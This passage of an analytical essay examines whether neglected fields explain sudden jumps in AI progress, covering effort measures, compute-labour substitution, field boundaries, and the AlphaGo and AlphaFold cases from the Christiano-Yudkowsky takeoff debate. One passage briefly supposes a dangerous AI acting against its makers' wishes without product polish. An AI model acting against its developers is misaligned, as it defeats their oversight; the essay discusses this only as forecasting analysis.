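The assessor also has to decide how much of the work was directed at the result that jumped. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took part in the 2021 conversation, asked why DeepMind had put so much effort into Atari games if it didn't find them interesting. Christiano answered that learning a game from two hours of play is only one of many different problems in Atari. Beth Barnes, another participant, said a friend at DeepMind had told her that the company had tried something like EfficientZero's central idea earlier, when it wasn't yet concentrating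 on learning from little practice. By that account, the idea didn't help with what the company wanted at the time, and the company seems to have ignored it for a while afterward.

The Atari test would look neglected if the count included only work on that test, but crowded if it included all of DeepMind's work on games. Barnes's story supports the narrow count, since a team may try the right idea and drop it because it is looking at a different result. But the narrow count leaves out work that helped, including MuZero, on which EfficientZero was based. Reporting both figures would be safer than choosing one.

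Suppose that 60 of the 300 researchers in the glue field are trying to improve the score on the standard test, and the others study related questions, such as how glue ages. If only those 60 count, the field has fewer than 100 researchers and is neglected.

### Data and ideas from elsewhere

Many AI projects depend on public data that others collected for another purpose, and the data may have cost far more than the AI work that uses it. Suppose the glue programs learn from 40,000 laboratory measurements that cost $50,000 each. The data then cost $2 billion, about 40 times what the field spends on research in a year.

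The $2 billion cost of the data belongs in a separate column from the field's other spending, to show how much a newcomer could get for free. Anyone can download all the measurements, and a good program can learn more from a larger collection. Expensive public data therefore makes a large jump easier, whereas effort by rival programmers is supposed to make one harder. Adding the two together would make the field look extremely crowded because of data that actually helps newcomers. Real figures for the cost of data are scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates even of what AI companies themselves spend on it.

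Research effort is also hard to count because ideas cross between fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. Language models use them, but the inspiration came largely from computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves out that research, while adding all vision papers would include much work that never helped language models. Ho and Whitfill found no clear way to correct for this. Their other measure of effort, based on the staff and compute of AI companies, similarly omits the academic research that the companies use.

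### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

Economists often combine different inputs into a single number with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input. METR used one in July 2026 to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers. The result depended on how much of their work was coding, and on whether faster coding made the rest of their work more or less valuable.

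A common version for research effort combines researchers (L) and compute (K):

effort = [w · K^r + (1 − w) · L^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The weight w shows how important compute is. The crucial number is σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is large, researchers can make up for a lack of compute by planning their experiments better. If σ is close to zero, each experiment needs a certain amount of compute, so extra researchers have to wait for it. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^w · L^(1 − w).

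The glue field has three times as many researchers as the crowded level, so L is 3, and a tenth of the compute, so K is 0.1. A field at the crowded level for both inputs would score 1. With equal weights, the glue field scores about 1.2 if σ is 2.58, which counts as crowded. At σ = 1 it scores 0.55. As σ approaches zero, the score falls toward 0.1, because only the scarcer input matters.

A shortage of compute therefore makes a field neglected only if its researchers can't work around the shortage. Calling the glue field neglected because it had few computers assumes a low σ, while calling it crowded because it had 300 researchers assumes a high σ.

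Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher, and the size of that change shows how easily compute can replace people. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes.

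They then repeated the calculation, assuming that research requires experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Compute had become cheaper, but the models had grown so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

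The two estimates correspond roughly to the glue field's scores of 1.2 and 0.1. The same companies and years can therefore support either answer, depending on whether compute means the amount of calculation or the number of large experiments it makes possible.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had figures for total staff instead of researchers, and filled in missing salaries from sources such as job adverts. They assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Wu's later article with Denain implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs that year. Most of the difference probably comes from what each source counts as training. A wrong ratio would do no harm if it stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed over time,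 the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

Other work from 2025 mostly assumed a value for σ. Ho and Whitfill used a Cobb-Douglas function as a baseline, which sets σ to 1. They took the weight of compute from its share of OpenAI's research spending, which they guessed was about 0.67. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same weight in a rough calculation of growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If compute grew half as fast but staff kept growing as before, that length would grow about 45% more slowly. Without staff in the calculation, it would grow 50% more slowly, so extra researchers make up for very little of the lost compute.

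The weight can also change whether a field counts as neglected. Even with σ at 2.58, raising the weight of compute from 0.5 to 0.67 reduces the glue field's score from 1.2 to 0.7, so the field counts as neglected again.

Some historical evidence counts against a very low σ. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post from the research institute Forethought, estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the human work on the most advanced AI had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If researchers and compute had to grow in step, the commenter argued, most of that extra compute should have been useless. This is a fair objection to using one low value of σ over such a large range. But σ could still be low over smaller changes, and the kind of experiment researchers need has changed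 along with their computers.

The question was still open in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which a company randomly assigns its teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling either alone would hardly help but doubling both would help a lot, σ is low.

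These estimates come from a few of the richest AI companies, and a small academic field could be quite different. The formula also has no term for engineering. Until somebody measures σ in more ordinary fields, a combined score for neglect will mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

### Reporting every measure

Supporters can protect the neglect explanation by choosing the measure after a jump. Suppose neglect has nothing to do with jumps, and a field is equally likely to be crowded or neglected on each of the four measures, independently of the others. A jump then counts against the explanation only if its field was crowded on all four, which happens one time in 16. After ten jumps, supporters would on average have had to admit fewer than one counterexample. Real measures overlap, as people and money do in the glue field, so the protection is weaker than this but still considerable.

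There is currently no good reason to prefer any of the four measures, although requiring everyone to use the same one would remove the choice. The alternative is to publish the result for every reasonable measure, which statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*. The glue field would have 16 versions, because each of the four measures can cover one year or all years, and broad or narrow effort.

Suppose all four kinds of effort have grown by 5% a year for so long that the accumulated total of each is 21 times this year's amount, and that a fifth of each goes into improving the test score. The assessor sets the crowded level for accumulated effort at ten times the crowded level for yearly effort.

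| Measure | This year, all work | This year, on the test | All years, all work | All years, on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 300 (crowded) | 60 (neglected) | 6,300 (crowded) | 1,260 (crowded) |
| Spending, $ million | 48 (crowded) | 9.6 (neglected) | 1,008 (crowded) | 202 (crowded) |
| Compute, $ million | 0.5 (neglected) | 0.1 (neglected) | 10.5 (neglected) | 2.1 (neglected) |
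| Engineers | 5 (neglected) | 1 (neglected) | 105 (neglected) | 21 (neglected) |

The field is crowded under six versions of the test and neglected under ten. This split doesn't measure how neglected the field is, because the versions overlap and nobody has shown that they deserve equal weight. Anyone who calls the field neglected therefore has to say which version they mean. When neglect is measured by counting researchers, the result depends on whether old work is included.

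The method becomes more useful with many fields, because a study could then compare how often jumps occurred in crowded and neglected fields under each of the 16 versions. If jumps were much more common in neglected fields under nearly every version, the explanation would be well supported and the choice of measure would hardly matter. If jumps were about equally common in both groups under nearly every version, a supporter could not defend the explanation by picking the one exception.

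A mixed result would also be informative. If jumps were more common where compute was scarce but not where researchers were scarce, the broad claim about neglect would have to be narrowed to the claim that jumps happen when somebody brings large computers to a field that has lacked them. This would support Christiano's forecast, because the most powerful AI already has enormous amounts of compute. If jumps were instead more common where engineering was scarce, the forecast would depend on whether AI companies had left any large engineering jobs undone, and their computing budgets would be little evidence of that.

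Before anybody looks at the jumps, the study has to fix its list of versions, the level at which a field counts as crowded, and the result that would count as failure. Otherwise a supporter could add a seventeenth version that happens to give the right answer, or raise the compute level from $5 million to $50 million. Even a fixed list leaves open how broadly to define the field. All 16 versions use glue-strength prediction as the field, and nearly every number in the table would be different if it were all of materials science.

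## Deciding which field was neglected

An assessor who counts the effort in glue-strength prediction has already chosen glue-strength prediction as the field. In February 2022, a reader of the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's forecasts depend heavily on choices like this one. If supporters of the neglect explanation can choose the field boundary (which people and projects count as working on the same problem), they can keep narrowing the field around a successful project until it includes hardly anyone else.

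### Startups, aeroplanes and Technology X

The objector began with startups, an example Yudkowsky had used. Small software companies sometimes succeed where large ones have failed. The large companies had plenty to gain, since they often pay a great deal to buy the startup, and many investors look for such companies. Software is crowded, so these successes seem to count against the neglect explanation. A supporter can answer that the startup's problem was neglected because no other company was working on it. But the supporter needs a reason to define the field as that problem rather than all software, or something in between. The Wright brothers raise the same difficulty, since whether their field was neglected depends on whether it includes balloons and airships.

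The objector's main example was a small group that builds world-transforming AI with a new technique, "Technology X". A supporter could call Technology X neglected even though AI was crowded. Someone might reply that such an AI would have to be good at science, and that many people already apply AI to science. The objector rejected this reply because it amounts to drawing another boundary, around AI for science, without a reason to prefer it.

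Even if Technology X did not transform the world at once, it might change the pace of research as much as deep learning did (the training of large neural networks, which took over AI research in the 2010s). Transformative AI could then arrive well before earlier trends implied. A supporter of the neglect explanation could excuse that too, by pointing out how few people had worked on the technology when it first appeared.

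### Narrow fields jump more often

One reader didn't see a problem, since Christiano's model already implies that progress will look jumpier in a narrower field. In a broad field, the ups and downs of its many parts average out. If a broad field consists of 100 equally important narrow ones, and one of them leaps 20 years ahead of its trend, the broad field moves only 0.2 years ahead. Another reader recalled the chip designer Jim Keller's description of Moore's Law as a series of separate techniques, each of which works for a while and then has to be replaced. Chip density rose steadily through these changes.

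The objector accepted this point but asked how to average the parts. The Manhattan Project might be a small jump in military technology if every kind of weapon counts equally, though its effect on the world was enormous. The weights make a large difference. If the narrow field that leaped 20 years accounts for half of the broad field's weight, the broad field moves ahead by 10 years instead of 0.2.

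The reply also makes the neglect explanation too easy to confirm. Narrower fields have fewer people and more jumps, so in a study that mixes narrow and broad fields, most jumps will occur in the fields with fewer people. This would happen even if adding people to a given problem did nothing to smooth progress on it. Researchers therefore have to compare fields of similar breadth to test whether neglect explains the jumps.

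### Counting the failures

Another reader thought the objector should look at all startups, not just the winners. If startups as a group earned returns of 100% while the rest of the economy earned 5%, Christiano's model would be wrong. If they earned 10% once failures were included, that would look like an ordinary reward for taking risks.

The objector answered that progress can be smooth on average without actually being smooth. Suppose 1,000 startups each spend $1 million on the same problem, and 999 fail while one earns $1.1 billion. The group's return is an unremarkable 10%, even though all the progress came from one company. Average returns can therefore show whether investors overlooked a good opportunity, but not whether progress was smooth.

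Failed attempts still matter when measuring effort. In this example, 1,000 companies were working on the problem, but a supporter of the neglect explanation who counted only the winner would call it neglected. A measure of the effort put into building aeroplanes should likewise include the people who tried and failed before the Wright brothers.

How much a small team can do also depends on the industry. The reader who raised the failures noted that a handful of people can make a video game that earns tens of millions of dollars, while a self-driving car company has to raise billions for engineers and hardware. The reader still had some sympathy for the view that the first transformative AI would resemble a small team's surprise hit.

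### Defining the field by the task

Christiano's own reply was more useful. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art on a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. He thought this happened sometimes but accounted for a minority of progress.

On this definition, a field includes everyone trying to do a task, whatever approach they take. A jump therefore can't be attributed to neglect just because Technology X was obscure. If a small group's method suddenly did valuable work much better than the best existing AI, Christiano would have to count it as a jump in a crowded field.

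He was also willing to consider startups, but only those that had made rapid, unpredictable progress toward a technological goal. He believed such companies were responsible for a very small share of all technological progress. Nobody in the exchange counted them to check this impression, but a study could. Many successful startups would probably not qualify, because a company can win customers with a lower price or a more convenient product without improving on any technical record.

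For the Wright brothers, the result depends on the task. The first aeroplane could not compete with trains and ships as cheap transport, but as a powered flying machine it was a complete break with the past. In the conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky dismissed the cheap-transport reading. "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly," he wrote. He thought people could fit the event into a story about travel in hindsight, but nobody at the time could have used that story to predict it. This is a good reason to choose the task in advance, since cost per mile is an obvious measure of aviation only to people who know what aeroplanes became.

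Christiano, Ngo and colleagues returned to the aeroplane in a later conversation. Christiano linked the small number of inventors to the low value of the first machine. He said it needed much more work before it was important, and that an industry grew up as that work went on. Bensinger said this could mean either that the Wright brothers knew a valuable secret others had missed, or that many people could see that an aeroplane was possible but that inventing one wouldn't make them rich. Christiano thought the brothers did know a few things others didn't, but that small ideas rarely have a big effect without a lot of further work.

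Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work. But he said that this might mean 20 people, or even 200, and that core research groups often work poorly with more than about 50. He argued that Christiano needed to show more than "a lot of work" to predict smooth progress: that the work would cost something like $100 billion, that several parties would spend $10 billion first, and that they would already get large benefits from that spending.

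Defining a field by its task does not settle how broad the task should be. If the task is "making money," the field is the whole economy, which is so large that almost no invention would register as a jump. The field for "learning an Atari game from two hours of play" is a few research groups. Christiano's definition prevents a supporter of the neglect explanation from defining the field by the winning technique, but a supporter could still choose a narrower task.

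### When a newcomer overtakes

Christiano also thought that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it replaces, and that people have to work on it for some time before it catches up. In a small field, nobody may notice until it overtakes the old one. In a large field, people usually notice well before that and invest a significant fraction of what they spend on the established technology. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning. An observer would therefore see two smooth curves and could estimate when they would cross.

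Suppose an established technology scores 100 and improves by 10% a year, while a newcomer scores 10 and doubles every year.

| Year | Established technology | Newcomer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 20 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 40 | 121 |
| 3 | 133 | 80 | 133 |
| 4 | 146 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 161 | 320 | 320 |

The newcomer takes the lead late in the fourth year, when the best result rises by only 20%. A year later, the best result has doubled and is about seven years ahead of the old trend. The record alone would have given little warning of this change, but someone following both technologies could have seen it coming by the second year. If the field is everyone working on the task, it includes the newcomer from the start, so the newcomer's early scores belong in the data.

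The objector similarly thought that new ideas tend to change the speed of progress rather than cause an immediate jump. The disagreement was over how much warning people would get. Another gradualist in the discussion suggested that at least three years before transformative AI, outsiders could tell from comparing the trends which technology would get there first. Christiano allowed for one kind of surprise, in which a large private project does perhaps 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, but he thought such projects were becoming rarer.

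The objector replied that a technology goes from a theoretical idea to a working demonstration, then a laboratory record and finally a commercial product, and that it can overtake its rivals in the laboratory long before it does so in the market. Christiano had just described the deep learning of early 2022 as useless for virtually all tasks, though he expected it to overtake people and other software before long. The objector pointed out that deep learning had already overtaken its rivals in laboratory results.

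Anyone who forecasts smooth progress therefore has to specify the stage of development they mean. The objector thought that dangerous AI might not need to be a finished product. Much of the work of turning a laboratory system into a product goes into making it easy to use and connecting it to other programs, and an AI that acted against its makers' wishes could do without either. But the objector conceded that the first such system might run extremely slowly, and that speeding it up could take long enough to make the takeoff gradual.

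Even if the curves behave as Christiano expects, nobody can plot the newcomer's curve before the newcomer exists. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look quite different within 20 years, but unlikely within five. The objector thought this was much less predictable than "smooth progress" suggests.

### A small group with the decisive method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes something close to Technology X. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, or even be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects that someone will eventually discover a much more efficient kind of AI that learns as the human brain does, and he points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as proof that such an algorithm exists. He thinks the algorithm is fairly simple and that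 a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train it to human level.

Byrnes guesses that, once this kind of AI does anything impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, over no more than about two years. Until then, it would be a minor research topic with a few enthusiasts and perhaps some niche commercial uses. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

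If this happened, a supporter of the neglect explanation could describe it in several ways. The field could be brain-like algorithms for AI, which was neglected because hardly anyone had been working on it. It could also be the study of the cortex, which was crowded, since Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. Or it could be AI in general, which was more crowded still. By the hypothetical formula for the gain from new effort, 30 person-years would be worth almost ten years of progress in a field with 20 person-years of past work, but only about eight weeks in a field with 2,000.

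Christiano's definition removes most of the freedom to choose which field counts as neglected. Companies already spend heavily on AI that can do human intellectual work, and Byrnes expects the new method to overtake everything they have built without first attracting a significant share of their investment. Christiano expects that investment to come before the new method overtakes the old ones. A supporter who had adopted Christiano's definition beforehand would have to count Byrnes's scenario, if it happened, as a serious failure of the neglect explanation.

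Byrnes expects Christiano to answer that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but gives a few examples of ideas that people could have had earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Wheeled suitcases are weak evidence about a crowded field unless many people had been trying to make luggage easier to carry.

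He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He wasn't sure that billions of dollars would have produced a proof. He also didn't think a proof had to be complicated just because it was hard to find, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. A fairly simple method for building AI could likewise stay undiscovered.

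One reader answered Byrnes that weaker versions of the new method would come first. Developers would combine them with language models or run them on huge computers, and would get useful results more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. The reader added that the core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, yet researchers needed many years to develop it. Byrnes replied that the weaker versions would exist but wouldn't do anything language models couldn't already do, so few people would care about them. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long series of improvements to language models came from their dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI would not share.

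Another reader argued that evolution keeps a change only if it is useful at the time. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have helped a little by itself, so AI researchers who copied only some of them should also get something useful. Another reply compared this to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

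These arguments leave Byrnes's scenario possible but give little reason to expect it. One critic of *Foom & Doom 1* complained that only Byrnes's intuition supported the claim that a small, little-known group would suddenly reach the frontier. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess, and it leaves out the long and difficult work needed before the method does anything impressive. The scenario is useful for testing the neglect explanation because it describes in advance a jump that the explanation's supporters should find very surprising.

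### A rule for field boundaries

Researchers can prevent most disputes about boundaries by defining each field as a task and a metric, never as a technique. They should then publish a list of every project that tried to improve the metric by any method, including those that failed. If they later learn of a secret project, they can add it and report the result with and without it.

They should also report the result for one narrower and one wider task, chosen at the same time as the main one. In the invented glue field, the main task is to predict a glue's strength from its recipe. The narrower task could cover only glues for metal, and the wider one could include plastics and coatings. Suppose a field counts as crowded once it has 100 researchers, and a jump must equal at least ten years of earlier progress.

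| Boundary | Researchers | Years of progress gained at once | Result for the neglect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glues for metal | 40 | 25 | Fits: a jump in a neglected field |
| All glues | 300 | 12 | Counts against it: a jump in a crowded field |
| Glues, plastics and coatings | 2,500 | 1 | Fits: no jump in a crowded field |

A supporter could avoid the counterexample in the middle row by defining the field narrowly enough that it counted as neglected, or broadly enough that the jump disappeared. A study should therefore score the case by the main boundary and use the other two to show readers how easily the score could have been different. A study of many fields should compare fields of similar breadth, so that breadth alone can't produce a link between neglect and jumps.

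## Go and protein folding scored on each measure

AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are the jumps people cite most often in this debate. Both fields had a standard metric before DeepMind started working on them, so an assessor can define each field by its task, which is winning at Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. The assessor then has to measure the size of each jump and how much effort had gone into the field beforehand, in people, money, compute and engineering.

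### How far ahead of schedule Go programs were

In September 2021, during a discussion of AI forecasts with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to measure the jump in Go. Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Christiano estimated that programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that by 2012 the best played like strong amateurs.

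Christiano started with the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. It was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier. The old trend would have added about four stones in that time, so this version was at most a year ahead of the trend, and Christiano attributed one stone of the improvement to greater computing power. He also put it within one or two stones of the best human players, a gap that DeepMind could close with more computing power. He concluded that beating the best humans was not a big jump in itself.

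At least one earlier forecast supports him. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, about a year too soon. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade, and news coverage of AlphaGo emphasized such forecasts. But progress slowed for a while after 2011, so repeating Yamashita's calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

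Christiano then conceded that he had understated the jump, because AlphaGo was a prototype and was still improving very fast. He next considered its strongest successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017 and which learned only by playing itself. (Christiano called it AlphaZero, the name of a later program that also plays chess.) AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, which put DeepMind seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed three of those stones to computing power and suggested that the program had arrived about six years early, or perhaps five.

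### Stones or Elo

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He said the Elo rating was the obvious metric, and he worried that somebody had looked back and tried different metrics until one made AlphaGo look predictable. He asked what progress in chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap, however many stones it amounted to.

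In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference in ratings. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%.

Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant only a fixed difference in Elo, which DeepMind had put at 230 points. He added that the graph of the trend dated from 2014, so nobody could have chosen its metric to make AlphaGo look ordinary. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites the report he relied on as a 2013 study by Katja Grace.

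This answers the charge of hindsight well, but the old data have another weakness. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that ratings are poor for the period before programs played on a popular online server. Programs tended not to enter human tournaments, so they had no proper ratings. The trend since 1980 is therefore less certain than a figure of one stone a year suggests.

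Christiano then repeated the calculation in Elo points. He put earlier progress at about 200 points a year and the new program at about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of schedule

He subtracted at least two years for the better hardware the program used while playing, and some more for errors in the ratings, which left seven to nine years. He later added a note giving ten years as his best guess.

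| What Christiano compared | Years ahead of schedule |
|---|---|
| The version that beat Fan Hui, in stones | 0 to 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, in stones, after allowing for compute | 5 to 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, in Elo, with no allowances | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero, in Elo, after allowances | 7 to 9 |
| His final best guess | 10 |

Yudkowsky was therefore right that the choice of metric mattered, even though nobody had chosen it to hide the jump. Most of the increase from five years to nine comes from the change of unit. Christiano describes the old trend as both one stone a year and 200 Elo points a year, but one stone a year would be 230 points. At 230 points a year, the lead before allowances falls from 11 years to about nine.

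The 3,200 points are also uncertain. By the formula, the weaker of two players that far apart would win about one game in 100 million, so testers can't measure the gap by playing the programs against each other and have to add up many smaller gaps between programs of similar strength. Christiano thought ratings based on a program's games against its own earlier versions exaggerate the gaps at the top. If the true difference were 2,600 points, the lead would be eight years, or six after allowing for hardware.

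AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress. Christiano's best guess for Go is exactly ten years, so Go may be a clear example of a jump or just miss the threshold, depending on the allowances made for hardware and self-play.

### What DeepMind brought to Go

Go was neglected on all four measures before DeepMind started working on it. Even Facebook had only one or two people working on its program, darkforest. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who already knew a great deal about computer Go.

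The difference in spending must have been large too. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero at very roughly $10 million. The budgets of the earlier programs are harder to establish, but projects with one or two programmers can't have cost nearly that much.

DeepMind's largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. In 2018, OpenAI compared the largest AI experiments of different years. AlphaGo Zero was the largest, using about 300,000 times as much computing as the record experiment of six years before. Christiano also said that even the AlphaGo prototype had involved much more engineering than any previous attempt at the game.

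AlphaGo played much better on more hardware. With the same basic software, its rating rose from about 2,200 on the smallest setup to well over 3,000 on the largest, roughly the gap between an amateur and a professional. At 200 points a year, that is more than four years of ordinary progress. Subtracting all four years from AlphaGo's lead would be wrong, because earlier programs did not run on the smallest setup either. A fair test would have been to run Crazy Stone or another rival on a cluster of similar size.

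In an earlier published exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he would plot Elo in Go against research spending as well as against time. He expected most reasonable formulas to be roughly right about the effect of going from a single programmer to a large DeepMind team, though he admitted he didn't know the history in much detail.

The hypothetical formula from earlier, in which every doubling of total effort brings the same gain, gives a rough check. The first Go program dates from 1968. If an average of two people had worked on the problem since then, they would have put in nearly 100 person-years by 2015. A DeepMind team of 20, working for two years, would have added 40. In a field that grows by a tenth each year, that equals about 3.5 years of progress, a third of Christiano's ten years.

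The same formula can explain the whole jump if effort means compute. To gain 11.5 years, DeepMind would have needed only twice as much computing power as all earlier Go projects combined, and it may well have used more. So even in Go, where the verdict is the same on every measure, how much of the jump neglect can explain depends on the measure used.

New ideas account for some of the jump in Go performance. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with neural networks that had learned to judge positions and suggest moves. An expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and an algorithmic search method, and considered it a more significant advance in AI technique than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

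Progress at Facebook suggests that neural networks could produce large gains without a large team. In the months before AlphaGo's victory became public, Facebook's program darkforest improved by two or three amateur ranks after its developers combined its neural network with search. Each rank is worth about one stone, so one or two people made two or three years of ordinary progress within months. Another program, Zen, improved quickly around the same time, reportedly for the same reason. Go was probably due for a burst of progress when neural networks reached it from other parts of AI, and DeepMind made that burst much larger.

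Training a strong Go program has since become much cheaper. According to *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), David Wu's open-source program KataGo cut the computing needed to train a very strong player about 40-fold in 2020. With AI now writing much of the code, a few thousand dollars of rented computing is enough to reproduce what once took DeepMind a team and millions of dollars. But that is the cost of repeating a known result, and we can't infer from it whether a small group could have discovered the method in 2015.

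### Chess as a comparison

Chess attracted far more effort than Go, and its programs improved more smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists chess engines among Christiano's favourite comparisons, and AlphaGo and AlphaFold among Yudkowsky's. AI Impacts examined the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump of more than ten years' progress.

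Part of the apparent contrast with Go comes from the threshold. In a separate analysis of the same ratings, AI Impacts found a 2007 jump worth a bit over five years. Christiano's lower estimates for Go were five and six years. On those figures, the largest jump in the crowded game was about the same size as the jump in Go, the neglected one.

The Swedish ratings also leave out the chess projects that most resembled AlphaGo. The association tests programs that its members can run on ordinary computers, which excluded Deep Blue because it needed special hardware, and AlphaZero because DeepMind did not release it. Yudkowsky guessed that a full graph of chess would show a small jump for Deep Blue, then a levelling off, then another jump for DeepMind's programs. But he had no strong view, and he couldn't remember anyone being surprised by a break in the chess trend. He also pointed out that DeepMind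 wanted simpler software that could learn several games, rather than the strongest possible chess player, so its aim was different from AlphaGo's.

AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to learn several games with one system. It said that such a jump would lead it to expect more jumps around the arrival of human-level AI, provided that people had already been trying to improve that ability. That condition matches the role of targeting in the neglect explanation.

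Even a perfect contrast between the two games would be weak evidence. If neglect had nothing to do with jumps and exactly one of the two games had a jump, that game would be the neglected one half the time.

Chess and Go also differ in ways unrelated to how many people worked on them. Counting the pieces on a chessboard gives a fair idea of who is winning, so chess programs could keep improving by searching further ahead on faster computers. No simple count works as well in Go, and programs lacked a good way to judge positions until neural networks provided one. Progress in Go might therefore have come in larger jumps than in chess even with ten times as many programmers. Only a comparison of many games, with a record of how much effort each had attracted, could separate the effect of such differences from the effect of neglect.

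The comparison gives Christiano's side some support, because it shows that a program can pass through the whole range of human ability gradually when people work on it for decades. Anyone who treats AlphaGo as typical of how machines overtake people has to explain why chess was different.

### The protein contest

Protein structure prediction is a harder case for the neglect explanation, because far more people were working on it. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids easily, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive, so researchers have long tried to predict it by computer.

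Since 1994, researchers have tested their protein-folding programs every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). According to *AlphaFold at CASP13*, the organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes other scientists have found but not yet made public, so nobody can fit a program to the answers. In the hardest category, called free modelling, the shapes are unlike any already known.

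The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a program has put in the right place. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who took part in the 2018 contest, writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that random guesses score about 20, a prediction with the right overall shape about 50, and one with nearly every detail right more than 90.

In an earlier essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi described the trend before DeepMind arrived. For about ten years, the best scores in free modelling hardly moved. Then academic groups learned to use evolutionary data to infer which parts of a protein touch. If two parts tend to mutate together across species, they are probably in contact in the folded shape. This method began to raise scores in 2014 and raised them sharply in 2016.

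DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in 2018. AlQuraishi calculated that it had improved on the 2016 result by about 1.8 times the average gain of the previous two contests. The second-best entry, from Yang Zhang's group, had improved by almost exactly that average. The blogger automatic-ally (2018), in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, put AlphaFold's score at about 58, compared with 40 in 2016.

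AlphaFold thus made 3.6 years' worth of progress in two years, a jump of only 1.6 years. AlQuraishi noted that academic groups had made an equally large advance between 2014 and 2016, which drew few or no headlines.

AlphaFold 2 was much more impressive. In 2020 it achieved a median score of 92.4 across all categories and gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. The first AlphaFold had been best for about a third. For some proteins, AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 while the next-best program scored around 20, which is no better than chance. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. The research blog Blopig (2020) reproduced the official ranking, in which David Baker's group came second, far behind AlphaFold 2.

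AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, so AlphaFold 2 came up to eight years earlier than he had forecast. He wrote that he had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid.

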